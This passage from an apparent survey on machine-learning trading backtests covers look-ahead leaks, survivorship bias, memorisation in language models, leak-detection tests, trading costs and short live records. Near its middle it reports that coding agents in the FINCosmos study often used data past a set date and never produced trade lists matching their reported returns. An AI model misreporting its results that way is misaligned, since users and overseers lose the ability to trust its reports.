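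The near-zero effect of trading at the same day's close is reassuring for Fischer and Krauss, whose simulation made that assumption. But the result may not apply to their strategy, which was mostly one-day reversal. When a share's last trade is at the bid, it closes below its mid-price, and on average part of that difference disappears by the next close. A simulation that buys at the recorded close counts this as profit, although a buyer who pays the ask wouldn't earn it. This matters less over the 5 or 20 days that the benchmark's models forecast.

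Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made their leaks blatant, and most researchers would distrust a Sharpe ratio of 20. But a slight leak in one input out of thirty might raise a ratio from 0.5 to 1.5, which looks like the result of a good model. They also changed only one rule at a time, so the study doesn't show how leaks combine. It covers only large companies and portfolios without short sales, and it doesn't model trading within the day or the effect of the fund's own trades on prices. Its list of shares doesn't reflect changes in the index's membership over time.

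### Shuffled splits

Some researchers split their examples between training and test at random, which puts the days before and after each test day into training. Sitaula and Opitz count splits that ignore time order among the common flaws in the literature. Suppose a network trains on Tuesday's and Thursday's closing prices and has to forecast Wednesday's. Its inputs include slow-moving figures, such as the price level and an interest rate, that nearly identify the date, so it can forecast something close to the average of the two prices.

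For a random walk, the average of Tuesday's and Thursday's prices estimates Wednesday's price with a typical error 1/√2, or 71%, as large as the error from repeating Tuesday's price. It also gets the direction of Wednesday's move right 75% of the time. (The move from Tuesday to Thursday has a correlation of 0.71 with its first half, and two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign in ½ + arcsin(0.71)/π of cases.) A network given Thursday's price could therefore beat the persistence baseline by a wide margin on prices that nobody can forecast.

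### Labels that cross the split

Splitting by date leaves a smaller leak at the boundary between the training and test sets. If the label is the return over the next five trading days, and a researcher trains on examples to the end of 2023 and tests from 2 January 2024, the labels for the last five training days depend on prices from the test period.

| Training example, at the close of | Label ends at the close of | Known before the test starts? |
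|---|---|---|
| Thursday 21 December | Friday 29 December | yes |
| Friday 22 December | Tuesday 2 January | no |
| Tuesday 26 December | Wednesday 3 January | no |
| Wednesday 27 December | Thursday 4 January | no |
| Thursday 28 December | Friday 5 January | no |
| Friday 29 December | Monday 8 January | no |

A trader who trained the network over the New Year holiday wouldn't have had the last five labels, because they depend on January prices. The label of 29 December shares four of its five daily returns with the label of 2 January, the first test example, so the two have a correlation of 0.8 if daily returns are independent. Purging, which López de Prado introduced, means dropping such training examples, in this case those from 22 to 29 December.

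Longer horizons increase both the leak and the amount of training data that purging removes. Losing five days out of several years matters little, but at a horizon of 365 trading days, the longest that Mostafa and colleagues tried, a researcher has to drop the last 365 training days of every share.

In cross-validation, each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, so there is a second boundary where training resumes after the test. Suppose the test part is January to March 2024, ending on Thursday 28 March. The label of that day runs to Friday 5 April, so purging removes the training examples from 1 to 4 April, whose labels share returns with it. Later examples can still contain information from the test period, for instance if their inputs include March's returns. An embargo therefore drops more of the data after the test. The Wikipedia article *Purged cross-validation* gives the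 example of a 5% embargo on 1,000 observations, which drops 50. If those are US trading days, the embargo runs from 1 April to 10 June and training resumes on 11 June. A walk-forward test needs only the purge, because it never trains on data that come after the test.

### Decomposing prices before the split

Many forecasting papers first split a price series into components, such as a slow trend and faster waves, usually with wavelets or mode decomposition, and then train a network on each component. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) reports that many published studies decompose the whole series before dividing the components into training and test periods.

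Smoothing a whole price series before a backtest leaks future prices because the smoothing tools use data from both sides of each date. A centred three-day average is the simplest example. If yesterday's price was $100, today's is $101 and today's smoothed value is $101.33, then tomorrow's price must be about 3 × 101.33 − 100 − 101 = $103. Wavelets use longer and more complicated weights, but a network trained on thousands of examples can learn to undo much of the averaging. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) states as a formal result that if the empirical wavelet transform is applied once to the whole series, the components for a test month contain information from later months.

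The remedy is to decompose again at every forecast date, using only the data up to that date. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), which forecasts electricity demand, describes three ways of doing so:

- Decompose all the past data at each date and give the network only the most recent values of each component.
- Decompose only the short window that the network reads.
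- Train a simple model to extend the series a little beyond its end, then decompose the extended series.

The third method exists because a two-sided filter is least reliable at the end of the data, where it has no later data to use. A trader needs the filter only at that point, so much of the apparent benefit of decomposition may disappear in a valid test.

It is unclear how much this leak has inflated published results for financial prices. *DSTNet* (2026) reviewed wavelet studies in finance and found that they don't explicitly address whether their transforms use only past data. It didn't estimate the bias, which would require rerunning each method with a valid transform. In *When Alpha Disappears*, a related leak from centred features added at least 4.67 to the yearly Sharpe ratio of trained models. If a decomposition study doesn't describe how it handled test dates, its results are therefore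 weak evidence that the network can forecast.

### Companies that survived

The list of shares can also contain information from the future. Suppose 100 companies were in an index ten years ago, and since then 90 have doubled in value and ten have gone bankrupt. An investor who put equal amounts into all 100 made 80%, or 6.1% a year. A backtest that uses today's list includes only the 90 survivors and shows a return of 100%, or 7.2% a year. This survivorship bias is larger for strategies that buy shares after a fall, because the shares that fell and never recovered are missing from the data. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM was a strategy of that kind, so it matters that they rebuilt the index's membership month by month.

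The US data in *When Alpha Disappears* probably have survivorship bias. Each of the 439 shares was present on at least half of the days, and at least 422 were present every day, so the list can include few companies that failed or were taken over. Both versions of each backtest use the same list, so most of the bias cancels out of the leakage gains, but it may make the valid ratios a little too high.

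Some look-ahead in the choice of assets is unavoidable. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) notes that a researcher can compute a bond's return for a month only if the bond traded near the end of both that month and the one before. Bonds with no later price therefore drop out when the portfolio is formed, which affects every study equally. Removing extreme returns using cut-offs from the whole sample is an avoidable mistake, because a trader couldn't have known those cut-offs at the time. The paper finds that this practice is widespread in bond research, although researchers rarely disclose it.

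*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading systems built on language models. Only 48 reported any control for survivorship, 50 reported a chronological data split and 47 reported when trades were executed. Studies that don't report these details may still have handled them correctly, but readers can't check.

### Pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained model can leak future information into a backtest even if every input predates the forecast. A network trained on data through 2023 and given only prices through 2009 still has parameters fitted partly to data from later years.

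*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how such training affects forecasts. Chen and colleagues used five time-series foundation models, three Chronos and two TimesFM, that Rahimikia and colleagues had trained on daily share returns, with a separate version for each year-end. The models received monthly stock-market returns since 1994 and forecast the average return above the risk-free rate over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, in the United States and 13 other markets.

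The experiment changed only the model's training date for each forecast. A forecast for 2010 should come from the version trained on data up to the end of 2009. The experiment compared that version with those trained on data up to the end of 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2012.

Among the models trained on US shares, those whose training data included future returns usually forecast worse. Their average squared error on the US market was higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median difference was 5.9% of the squared error of a simple benchmark, which forecasts the average of all past returns. The models' age alone doesn't explain this. In the example above, replacing the 2008 version with the 2009 version, which adds only valid data, reduced the error by an average of 0.7% of the benchmark's error. Replacing the 2009 version with the 2010 version increased it by 5.7%.

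The later versions were also worth less to an investor. Chen and colleagues calculated each strategy's certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return that an investor would value as much as the strategy. This return was lower for the later versions, by a median of 1.77 percentage points a year in the United States and 2.14 in the other markets.

They explain the result with a short piece of algebra. Let *e* be the valid forecast's error and *D* the change in the forecast when a later version replaces it. The new error is e − D, so the improvement in squared error is

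e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

The second term always adds to the squared error, so a change unrelated to the error makes forecasts worse on average. Suppose the valid forecast is one point too low. Raising it by half a point reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.25, while lowering it by half a point increases the squared error to 2.25. The average is 1.25, which is worse than the original 1. If *r* is the typical size of *D* divided by that of *e*, the change reduces the average squared error only if the correlation between *D* and *e*, computed without subtracting their averages, exceeds *r*/2. In the US tests *r* was 0.273, so the correlation had to exceed 0.137, but it was −0.014.

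The result depends on the training data. When the models trained on shares from many countries, the later versions beat the valid one in 12 of the 20 US combinations, with a median gain of 1.4% of the benchmark's error. With additional data on standard investment factors, the later versions were worse again, by a median of 3.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on later data always makes a backtest invalid but doesn't always inflate its results.

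That conclusion may not extend to other pretrained models. These networks learned from the daily returns of single companies, but the test used monthly returns of whole markets. Their inputs had no names or dates, and the test sequences didn't match those in the training data. A model tested on the same series it trained on could recall much more.

### Language models that remember prices

A language model can use names and dates to recall prices from its training data. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for past values of stock indices, individual share prices and economic statistics. On some dates it gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500. It recalled prominent shares and recent periods best, and showed no recall of anything after the cutoff.

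They then tested the usual remedies, one of which is to tell the model to ignore what happened after a certain date. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it whether quarterly US economic growth was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. That figure comes from nine quarters at most, so it's very imprecise, but the gap from 98% is too large to be due to chance.

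Another remedy is to hide names, dates and numbers. However, GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen after all of these were removed. It also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a model has seen the outcome in training, its forecasts can't show whether it has any skill, because skill and memorization could produce identical output. A poor forecast is inconclusive too, since the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

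Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimate how much memory adds to a trading signal. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence in its recall. The probability of "up" was 99.99% for Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan, when its share price briefly more than quadrupled.

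They then had the model rate news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company and compared the ratings with next-day returns. Within the training period, a rating one step better went with a return 0.21% higher. This difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third, for each standard deviation increase in how much the model remembered. Headlines might be more informative on the days the model remembers, which are often dramatic days at famous companies. But the effect disappeared in 2024, after the model's cutoff, so memory seems the better explanation.

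Other evidence shows that a model can recognise a period without using what it remembers. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave the language model gpt-6-luna undated descriptions of the US economy in 147 months. The model named the exact month 81% of the time and was within a month 99% of the time. But when it used the same descriptions to forecast a consumer-confidence index, its forecasts didn't repeat the errors in its memory of the index, as copied answers would have. The paper's system also beat a persistence forecast on large moves by 1.63 points in months the model couldn't recall, and by only 0.17 in months it could.

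Memory tests need a baseline other than chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked language models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. Models trained solely on text from before that date couldn't have known the answer, but they still reached an AUC of up to 0.64 because they could guess from the era. Comparing a modern model with chance, an AUC of 0.5, would count those guesses as memory.

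The cleanest alternative is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) warns that a fall in performance after the cutoff doesn't prove that the earlier results came from memory, because the market may have changed at the same time.

### Tests that find leaks

The most useful general check is to alter the future and see whether the past changes:

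1. Run the whole pipeline and save the trading signals up to some date, say 30 June 2022.
2. Replace all the data after that date with different values, for example the real returns in a random order.
3. Run everything again from the raw data, including the rescaling, the decomposition and any training, with the same random starting values.
4. Compare the signals up to 30 June 2022. If any of them has changed, information from after that date has leaked into it.

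Zhang, Li and colleagues tested ridge regression for leaks on the 2024 test year by altering the data for later days and checking whether earlier scores changed. The valid version's scores didn't change, while those of the version with centred features moved substantially. This check would miss a strategy that trades at the open on a signal computed from that same day's data, because altering later days doesn't affect the signal. To catch that leak, they replaced each day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. The valid version's Sharpe ratio changed only slightly, while the leaky version's fell by 35 on US shares and 20 on Chinese ones.

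Checks of this kind can find a leak but can't prove there is none. For example, a pipeline might use a later price only when volatility is high, and a check on calm dates would miss it. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in test pipelines and tried three ways of finding them. Comparing two runs with different future data missed 18. Cutting the data into pieces of different lengths and checking that the results agree missed all 33. A program that reads the pipeline's code without running it and tracks when each piece of data becomes available found all 33, but it also rejected some valid pipelines. Fonseca designed both the program and the planted leaks, so this result may overstate how well the program finds leaks.

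Fonseca also proves that no program can certify every possible pipeline if the data's values can affect when the data become available. Most real pipelines avoid this problem because their publication schedules are fixed in advance.

Researchers can also check for leaks without special software by running the whole pipeline on simulated prices that follow a random walk, where no valid strategy makes money on average. A Sharpe ratio well above zero over many simulations must come from a leak. This test would expose centred features, two-sided decomposition and same-day-open fills. It can't find survivorship bias in the real list of shares or data memorised by a pretrained model. Researchers have to check for those separately, by counting how many companies leave the list each year and by prompting the model to test what it has memorised.

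Automatic checks matter more as language models begin to write backtests. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to find their own data on the web and build a strategy for a simulated investor, without using anything from after a set date. In 25 of 120 sessions, the agent delivered the strategy that the investor wanted. In 15 of those 25, it also kept its data within the date limit, and in 14 of those 15 it also avoided look-ahead in the backtest. In all 120 sessions, the agent failed to deliver a list of trades that reproduced its reported returns.

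## Whether the gains exceed trading costs

Even a backtest without leakage can show a profit that trading costs would eliminate. Most of the returns in the sections above are before costs or after a flat charge of a few basis points. Real costs differ from share to share and rise with the amount of money invested.

### What a trade costs

A trader pays in five ways:

- Fees. Brokers and exchanges charge for trades, although some exchanges pay a small rebate when a waiting limit order fills.
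- The spread. A round trip with market orders costs one full spread. In 2019 this averaged 22 cents on shares of the cable company Charter, at a price of about $395, or 5.6 basis points.
- Price impact. A large order uses up the best-priced waiting orders, so the later parts of the order get worse prices.
- Borrowing. A short seller pays a fee to the owner of the borrowed shares. A fee of 0.5% a year comes to 0.002% per trading day, which hardly matters. A fee of 50% a year, for a share that is hard to borrow, comes to 0.2% a day.
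- Delay. The price may move between the forecast and the moment the order reaches the exchange.

### The break-even hit rate

Suppose every trade gains or loses the same amount *m*, a round trip costs *c*, and the hit rate is *p*. The average profit per trade is

pm − (1 − p)m − c = (2p − 1)m − c

which is zero when

p = ½ + c/(2m)

This is the formula for barrier labels again, with *m* as the distance to the barrier.

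| Size of the move | Round-trip cost | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 60% |
| 0.2% | 0.10% | 75% |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 75% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 100% |

In the last row, a trader who is right every time makes no profit. If the trading cost is larger than the price move, trading on even a perfect forecast loses money.

Short horizons are hard to trade because the typical price move shrinks with the horizon while the cost stays the same. If a share typically moves 1.5% in a day and its returns are independent, it moves about 0.29% in 15 minutes. At a cost of 0.10%, the break-even hit rate is 53% for the daily trade and 67% for the 15-minute one.

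For order-book networks, the profit calculation also has to allow for trades that end with the price about where it started. The share of trades that go right minus the share that go wrong, multiplied by the average size of the move, has to exceed the trading cost. In DeepLOB's tests on London shares, 72% of its "up" and "down" forecasts at the shortest horizon matched the label and 8% were the opposite. The average move would therefore have to be at least about 1.6 times the cost (1/0.64). This figure is too low, because the labels included price changes that had happened before the forecast.

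For slower strategies, turnover matters most. If each sale and each purchase costs five basis points, a fund that replaces its whole portfolio every day pays 0.10% a day, or about 25% a year over 252 trading days. Replacing the portfolio once a month would cost 1.2% a year. A fund that also sells short an equal amount, as Fischer and Krauss's daily LSTM strategy did, pays twice as much.

### Predictable shares and usable forecasts

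Forecasts can be worth least for the shares that are easiest to forecast. Briola and colleagues trained DeepLOB separately on 15 NASDAQ shares in each year from 2017 to 2019, at horizons of 10, 50 and 100 order-book updates. They labelled an example "up" if the mid-price rose by at least one tick (one cent for every share). They grouped the shares by average spread. Six large-tick shares, such as Bank of America and Pfizer, had spreads close to one cent. Six small-tick shares, such as Google and Charter, had spreads of about three cents or more. Three, including Apple, were in between.

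A one-cent tick is 3.4 basis points of a $29.40 Bank of America share but only 0.25 basis points of a $395 Charter share. Traders in large-tick shares like Bank of America therefore have few prices to choose from, and long queues of orders build up at the best bid and ask. The price changes when a queue runs out. Briola and colleagues note that traders rush to take the last orders, so the queue shrinks before the price moves, which may help the network. Small-tick shares like Charter have thin queues with empty price levels between them. The fifth level of the book may be five cents from the mid-price at one moment and fifty at another, which makes the network's inputs harder to interpret.

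However, the large-tick shares move rarely and by small amounts. In the test data, 94% of Bank of America's examples were labelled "stable" at a horizon of ten updates. A one-cent move also only just covers the spread. Suppose the bid is $29.39, the ask is $29.40, and both rise by a cent. A trader who bought at $29.40 can now sell at $29.40, so a perfect forecast earns nothing before fees. For Charter, a one-cent rise also counted as "up", although the spread was 22 cents.

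Briola and colleagues chose not to run a trading simulation. They argue that historical data alone cannot support one, because the researcher has to assume that orders always fill in time, cost nothing and leave the price unchanged. This objection is fair for simulations that trade at the mid-price, but too strict for small market orders, since the recorded quotes show roughly what a buyer would have paid.

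They propose measuring how often a network gets a complete transaction right, from opening a position to closing it. As in DeepLOB's trading simulation, a position lasts until the opposite forecast arrives. Applying the same rule to the true labels gives the potential transactions (PT), and applying it to the forecasts gives the executed ones (TT). The correct transactions (CT) are those that appear in both. The measure is

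p_T = CT / (PT + TT − CT)

Their example shows how far this can differ from the usual scores. In the sequences below, D, S and U stand for down, stable and up.

| | Sequence | Labels right | MCC | Transactions | p_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True labels** | D D U U U U D D S D U U U | | | 3 | |
| **Forecast A** | D D D D S S D D S D U U U | 9 of 13 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 |
| **Forecast B** | D S S U S S S D D S S D U | 4 of 13 | 0.11 | 3 | 1 |

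Forecast A misses the first rise completely, so a trader following it would stay short while the price went up. Forecast B is usually wrong, but it gives one correct signal during each rise and fall and never leads the trader to close a position too early.

The table below gives average results for the three groups of shares. Because p_T takes a lot of computing, its figures cover only the first half of the test data.

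| Shares | MCC, 10 updates | p_T, 10 updates | MCC, 50 updates | p_T, 50 updates | MCC, 100 updates | p_T, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-tick | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Medium-tick | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Large-tick | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

At ten updates, the large-tick shares had more than twice the MCC of the medium-tick ones but a lower p_T. Even the best average p_T was only 0.15, which would mean that about 26% of the network's transactions were correct if it made as many as the market offered.

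Keeping only confident forecasts raised the MCC but prevented transactions, because many of the discarded forecasts were needed to open or close a position. For Pfizer at 50 updates, ignoring forecasts with a probability below 90% raised the MCC from 0.38 to 0.74 but reduced p_T from 0.15 to zero.

The measure p_T penalises selective trading, because PT counts every transaction the market offered. A trader who took only 2% of the opportunities and got them all right would have a p_T of 0.02. The measure also leaves out prices, so a transaction can count as correct even if it earns less than the spread. It is good evidence that a high MCC doesn't guarantee usable signals, but it can't show whether any of the signals made money.

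### Why limit orders don't simply avoid the spread

A trader can try to save the spread by posting a limit order and waiting, but the order is most likely to fill when the price is about to move against the trader. Suppose the order is to buy at the best bid. If the price rises next, the order goes unfilled and the trader misses the gain. If the price falls through the bid, sellers have already filled every order there, so the trader has bought an asset that is now worth less.

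Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, measured this effect with real orders. For a week in February 2024, they kept a buy order at the best bid and a sell order at the best ask for a Bitcoin futures contract on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used the smallest size allowed and no forecasts, and cancelled an order whenever the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 55% filled. In the five seconds after a fill, the price moved against the order by about 0.8 basis points on average, leaving a loss of 0.3 after the exchange's rebate.

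The chance that a limit order filled was as low as 30% when it joined a long queue facing a short one, and above 90% in the opposite case. For a buy order, the price is likely to rise in the first case and fall in the second. Orders that filled from a long queue facing a short one lost an average of 0.06 basis points within a second if they were in the front tenth of the queue, and 0.78 if they were in the back quarter. A backtest that assumes every limit order is at the front of its queue will therefore greatly overstate profit.

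Albers and colleagues then tested common strategies on the data. Buying at the bid and selling at the ask without a signal lost almost 60% in just over three days, even with the rebates. Another strategy traded only when one queue was at least three times as long as the other, in the direction the imbalance implied. With market orders, it earned about one basis point per round trip before fees, but lost about two after paying the exchange's lowest fee of 1.5 basis points a side. With limit orders, it lost about half a basis point per round trip, because the orders usually missed the favourable moves.

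They conclude that easily predicted patterns are hard to profit from. They therefore tried to predict the harder cases, in which the queues point the wrong way. An order posted against the queues is likely to fill, and it profits if the price then reverses. They trained a logistic regression on 173 features of recent trading, and posted an order only when the predicted probability of a reversal exceeded a cut-off. At a cut-off of 24%, the average result improved from a loss of 0.44 basis points per round trip to a gain of 0.71 after rebates, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 11.97.

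That ratio comes from a test that lasted only about 3.5 days. Multiplying it by the square root of 3.5/365 gives a test statistic of about 1.2, so the profit could easily be luck, although the improvement over the strategy without a signal was significant. Albers and colleagues also warn that the result is unlikely to hold for larger orders.

Forecasts may be more useful to someone who has to trade anyway. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the sale of a fixed amount of Bitcoin within 100 seconds. Selling at once with a market order cost an average of $5.89 per coin relative to the starting mid-price. The best fixed limit order cost $0.56, but its average cost in the worst 5% of cases was $47.86, compared with $8.45 for the market order, because coins left unsold when the order didn't fill had to be sold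 later at a worse price. A network that forecast the order book and chose the type of order each time cut the average cost to $0.03, and its average in the worst 5% of cases was $41.69. The network saved much less over the fixed limit order than the fixed limit order saved over the market order, and the simulation relied on rough estimates of when orders would fill.

### Small and hard-to-trade companies

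Monthly strategies trade less often, but much of their profit can come from companies that are expensive to trade. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested whether machine-learning portfolios remained profitable without these companies. According to finews.asia, excluding microcaps (the smallest listed companies) cut adjusted returns by 62%, excluding companies without a credit rating cut them by 68%, and excluding financially distressed companies cut them by 80%. A 62% fall would reduce a return of 1% a month to 0.38%, before trading costs.

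*Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing* (2025) summarises their results as monthly returns of 0.92% to 1.87% on the full sample, after adjusting for six standard factors. Many of these returns were no longer statistically significant once the restrictions applied, and the deep-learning methods were affected most. Profits also depended on periods of high market volatility, when trading is riskier and usually more expensive. High turnover and extreme positions reduced profits further.

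Company size also mattered in a study by Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba, reported in Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies*. They found that machine learning predicted returns well for small companies and short horizons but gave disappointing results for large companies and long horizons. The study by Gu and colleagues is partly an exception, because their three-layer network did better on the 1,000 largest companies than on all shares.

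Avramov, Cheng and Metzker still found that the networks identified mispriced shares and that their signals remained profitable for purchases and in recent years. The profit on purchases matters in practice because a fund that only buys shares pays no borrowing fees. An early version of their comparison included the network from *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019). That paper objects that the numbers do not apply directly to its portfolios, which differed from those in the comparison. It also suggests including trading costs when building the portfolio, instead of removing difficult shares afterwards.

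### Price impact and the size of a strategy

A strategy can cover its costs with $1 million and lose money with $1 billion. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, assume that price impact is proportional to the size of the trade. For a single share, a trade of τ dollars moves the price by ½λτ, where λ measures how sensitive the price is to trading. The cost is the size of the trade times its impact:

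cost of one trade = ½λτ²

A trade ten times as large costs a hundred times as much. A purchase and a later sale of the same size cost λτ² together. If the forecast earns a fraction *g* of the money invested before costs, the profit is

gτ − λτ²

Suppose *g* is 0.20% and λ is 0.02% per million dollars, so a trade of $1 million moves the price by one basis point.

| Amount traded | Gain before costs | Cost of impact | Profit | Return |
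|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 | 0.18% |
| $5 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 0.10% |
| $10 million | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | 0 |
| $20 million | $40,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 | −0.20% |

Profit is largest at a trade size of g/(2λ), here $5 million, where impact uses up half of the gain. Beyond g/λ, or $10 million, the strategy loses money. These limits are the strategy's capacity. If impact instead grows with the square root of trade size, another common assumption, it uses up two-thirds of the gain at the most profitable size. A backtest that charges a fixed number of basis points would show the same percentage return for any amount of money under both assumptions.

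The value of λ is higher for small companies, which is one reason excluding them matters. It also changes from day to day, because the same order makes up a larger share of trading when volume is low. Goyenko (2025) therefore uses forecasts of trading volume instead of returns. When predicted volume is low, the trader trades less or not at all. Volume is not the target in most of this literature, but a good forecast of it would make any trading signal cheaper to use.

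### Including costs in training

Most studies forecast returns first and account for costs later. Jensen and colleagues show that this can work badly. They tested portfolios of US shares from 1981 to 2020 for an investor with $10 billion by 2020. A portfolio that used machine-learning forecasts and ignored costs had a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 before costs. After costs, its average return was negative however little money it put into shares. It relied on signals that faded quickly and worked mainly for small companies, such as the tendency of last month's losers to recover.

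They compared three ways of taking costs into account:

1. Forecast next month's returns without regard to costs, then choose a portfolio that balances the forecasts against risk and trading costs. The Sharpe ratio after costs was positive, but an investor who dislikes risk would still have been better off holding only the risk-free asset.
2. Do the same, but add extra settings that scale the forecasts and positions, and tune these on past results. This worked well.
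3. Skip the return forecasts and train the model to choose the portfolio directly, with trading costs already subtracted from the objective. This had a Sharpe ratio about 20% higher than the tuned version, and the benefit to a risk-averse investor was about 60% higher.

Training directly on the portfolio helps because trading costs make it worthwhile to hold shares for longer. A predicted gain of 1% next month and nothing afterwards may not cover the cost of buying and selling. A predicted gain of 0.3% a month for a year might, but a model trained only on next month's returns would rank the first higher. In the cost-aware model, the most important inputs were measures of value (whether a share is cheap relative to the company's finances) and quality (such as how profitable the company is), which change slowly.

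Larger investors did worse with the same method. They had to trade more slowly and give up some of the best forecasts, which were for shares that were expensive to trade. The Sharpe ratio after costs also fell as an investor took more risk, because larger positions move prices more. A Sharpe ratio after costs therefore means little without the amount of money it assumes. The costs in this study come from a model of price impact, not from actual trades, so the method's advantage over the tuned alternative would change if that model were wrong.

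Quantpedia's *The Expected Returns of Machine-Learning Strategies* also gives evidence that part of the gain survives. It describes a study that used an LSTM to combine known predictors of returns. The strategy earned 1.20% a month after costs and adjustment for six factors (t-statistic 3.46), although its turnover was above 50%. Common methods of reducing costs cut turnover but didn't improve the return after costs, which seems to conflict with Jensen and colleagues' result. Possibly, reducing trades after the forecasts are made removes good trades along with bad ones, while a model trained with costs can learn to rely on signals that last.

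The evidence from daily and order-book data is less encouraging. The profits Fischer and Krauss reported faded, and none of the DeepLOB studies shows a profit after deducting the spread.

### What papers should report

A paper's results are easier to judge if it reports the break-even cost, which is the average return before costs divided by the amount traded. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM earned 0.46% a day before costs and paid four charges a day, so its break-even cost was 0.115%, or 11.5 basis points per purchase or sale. For their logistic regression it was 6.5 basis points. A reader who knows what it costs to trade those shares can then see whether either strategy would have been profitable, even if the researchers assumed a different cost.

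The break-even trading cost depends on how a paper defines turnover, because some papers count only purchases and others count purchases and sales. The four-layer network of Gu and colleagues earned 2.26% a month, with a turnover of about 120%. Its break-even cost is 1.9% per dollar traded if that turnover includes both purchases and sales, and 0.9% if it includes only purchases. Both are far above the usual cost of trading shares in large US companies, so costs alone are unlikely to erase the profit on those, but shares in small companies can cost that much to trade.

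For daily and monthly strategies, a paper should therefore give:

- returns and Sharpe ratios after costs of, for example, 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 basis points per purchase or sale;
- turnover, with its formula, and the break-even cost;
- the same results for large companies only, and for purchases without short sales;
- the amount of money at which price impact would use up half of the gain.

Order-book studies need to simulate buying at the recorded ask and selling at the recorded bid, with a realistic delay and the exchange's fees. If a strategy uses limit orders, the researchers should state where in the queue they assume each order stands, and test the result with the order at the back. Live trading with small orders, as in Albers and colleagues' experiment, would be better evidence, though it can't show how large orders would affect the price.

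## Results on data the models had never seen

A forecast recorded before the market moves avoids most of the mistakes that spoil backtests. Nobody can smooth tomorrow's prices into the inputs, a pretrained model can't have memorised them, and a researcher can't try hundreds of networks on the test data before choosing one. But a group can still enter many models and advertise only the winner, and most live records are too short to separate skill from luck.

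### How long a record has to be

Suppose a strategy has a true yearly Sharpe ratio of *S*. A researcher who measures the ratio from *T* years of daily returns gets an estimate with a standard error of about 1/√T. For the true ratio to be two standard errors above zero, *S* must equal 2/√T, which gives

T = 4 / S²

A ratio of 1 therefore needs a four-year record, and a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen years. Even then, the test would miss real skill half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true ratio as above it. A normal draw falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time, so for an 80% chance of passing, the true ratio has to be 2.84 standard errors above zero instead of 2, which takes a record about twice as long.

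| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A live test of a few months can check a very fast strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3 or more, but it provides almost no evidence about a monthly or daily strategy with a ratio below 1. The same formula applies to beating an index, with the information ratio (the average return above the index, divided by the standard deviation of that difference) in place of the Sharpe ratio.

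Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, examined 26 records of language-model traders, each about a year long, and found that the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide. A trader with a measured ratio of 1 could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

The more teams enter a short contest, the harder it is to tell whether the winner was skilled or lucky. If 163 teams without skill traded independent portfolios for a year, the formula for the best of many attempts gives the winner an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.7. The typical entrant's result is better evidence, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out across teams.

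### The M6 contest

M6 was the sixth in a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, and the first to score the same teams on both forecasts and investment returns. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and results. Every four weeks from March 2022 to January 2023, teams submitted forecasts and portfolios for the same 100 assets, 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds. They could use any data and any method, so M6 was not limited to neural networks. Prizes totaled $300,000. Of the 226 teams, 163 entered at the start and competed over the whole year.

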